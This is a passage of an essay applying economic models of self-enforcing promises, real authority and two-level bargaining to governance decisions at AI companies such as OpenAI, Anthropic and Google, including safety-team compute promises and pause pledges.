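Suppose that a safety team's trust is worth $5 million a quarter to a company because the team stays, works hard and reports problems early. Taking the team's chips for a product launch would bring in $40 million. At *δ* = 0.9, the future trust is worth 9 × $5 million, or $45 million, so the company keeps its promise. At *δ* = 0.85, the trust is worth about $28 million, so the company breaks it. The break-even *δ* is just under 0.89.

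A small change in *δ* decides whether a promise holds, and the change need not come from impatience, because *δ* also depends on how likely the relationship is to continue. With interest at 2% a quarter and an 8% chance each quarter that the team will no longer exist, *δ* is 0.92/1.02, or about 0.90. If that chance rises to 13%, perhaps because the team's leader has fallen out with the chief executive, *δ* drops to about 0.85. The leader's loss of influence can therefore make a promise fail even though nobody has become greedier or less sincere.

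The calculation also makes the promise look more credible by assuming that a boss who breaks it loses the team's trust permanently. If the team trusts the boss again after four quarters, the loss at *δ* = 0.9 is only about 15, far less than the gain of 40 from breaking the promise. The calculation also assumes that the team notices the breach. Vague wording such as "secured to date" weakens a promise by making it harder to tell when the boss has broken it.

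This gives a way to estimate *B*, the loss from breaking a commitment, when no law or contract adds to it. It also explains why a company may keep many small promises and break one large one. With *δ* at 0.9 and trust worth 5, the company will resist every temptation below 45, so it will have an excellent record until it faces a temptation of 60.

Baker and colleagues add that a boss who can see exactly what she would gain by overruling a decision is more tempted to do so than one who knows little about it. They also consider divestiture, in which a company sells a unit and gives up the right to overrule it. DeepMind's founders sought something in between when they asked Google for a separate legal structure, but Google refused to give up that right.

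### Which model explains which case

The self-enforcing promise model best explains what happened to OpenAI's promise of computing power. Executives could withdraw the promise whenever they set a budget, they had much to gain from using the chips elsewhere, and the researchers could punish them only by leaving. Milgrom and Roberts explain the requests and refusals that followed the promise well. The two-level bargaining model adds little, because no outside agreement required the team's consent.

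Anthropic's pause pledge also fits Baker and colleagues' condition. In 2023 the company would have gained almost nothing by dropping it. By 2026 keeping it might have meant years without a better model, and the value of outsiders' trust is unlikely to have grown as quickly. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in the same week also fits, since refusing sacrificed much less. A simpler explanation is that its leaders still believed in the restriction they kept and not in the one they dropped. The evidence does not show which explanation is right.

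Explaining Google's behavior takes two models, one for 2018 and one for 2025. In 2018 employees withheld ratification, and the company could not easily have done the work without them. By 2025 military contracts were worth more and employees had less leverage, so Google's leaders could treat the pledge as a promise whose value had fallen.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model explains the years before Altman's dismissal. The directors had formal authority but depended on him for information, so he held much of the real authority. The model is less helpful for the five days after the dismissal. It gives the subordinate no option to quit, because every decision in it leaves him at least as well off as doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole say that quitting emerges naturally in a variant where the superior's choice can badly hurt the subordinate, which is much closer to OpenAI in 2023. Putnam's concept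 of informal ratification describes those five days more simply, since the people who had to carry out the decision refused.

Real authority is again the better guide to OpenAI's risk thresholds. The people who ran the tests and could say whether the safeguards were ready held most of the power, although the chief executive kept the final decision. But Aghion and Tirole's theory cannot explain why OpenAI's leaders listened more closely in August than in February. The break-in at Hugging Face made a difference, and its effect had little to do with who knew more about the model.

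A defender of two-level bargaining can concede most of this, because Putnam never offered a theory of ordinary management. His model fits much better when two organisations negotiate. He quotes a remark attributed to John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, that talks between two parties usually take three agreements, because each party must also reach one internally. Amodei and Altman both needed agreement inside their companies to admit evaluators, and at OpenAI the promise in Altman's post had shrunk by the time it reached the staff who had to grant the access. None of the models of a single boss and a subordinate includes an outside evaluator such as METR.

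Economists have also begun to treat companies this way. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi study how a group's internal rules affect its power against another group and how unequally its members share the result. They model countries negotiating a treaty, but an employer's summary of the work lists unions bargaining with firms, and shareholders of two firms forming a joint venture, as the same kind of situation.

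The model also suits a firm where the chief executive cannot replace someone who has the power to refuse. Few AI companies have had such a person, so the model fits many of these cases badly. Anthropic now has a trust that can elect most of its directors, and OpenAI has a safety committee with the legal power to halt a release. If the two companies negotiated a limit on training, Amodei could plausibly tell Altman that Anthropic's board would reject a proposal, and that he had not chosen the directors responsible and could not remove them.
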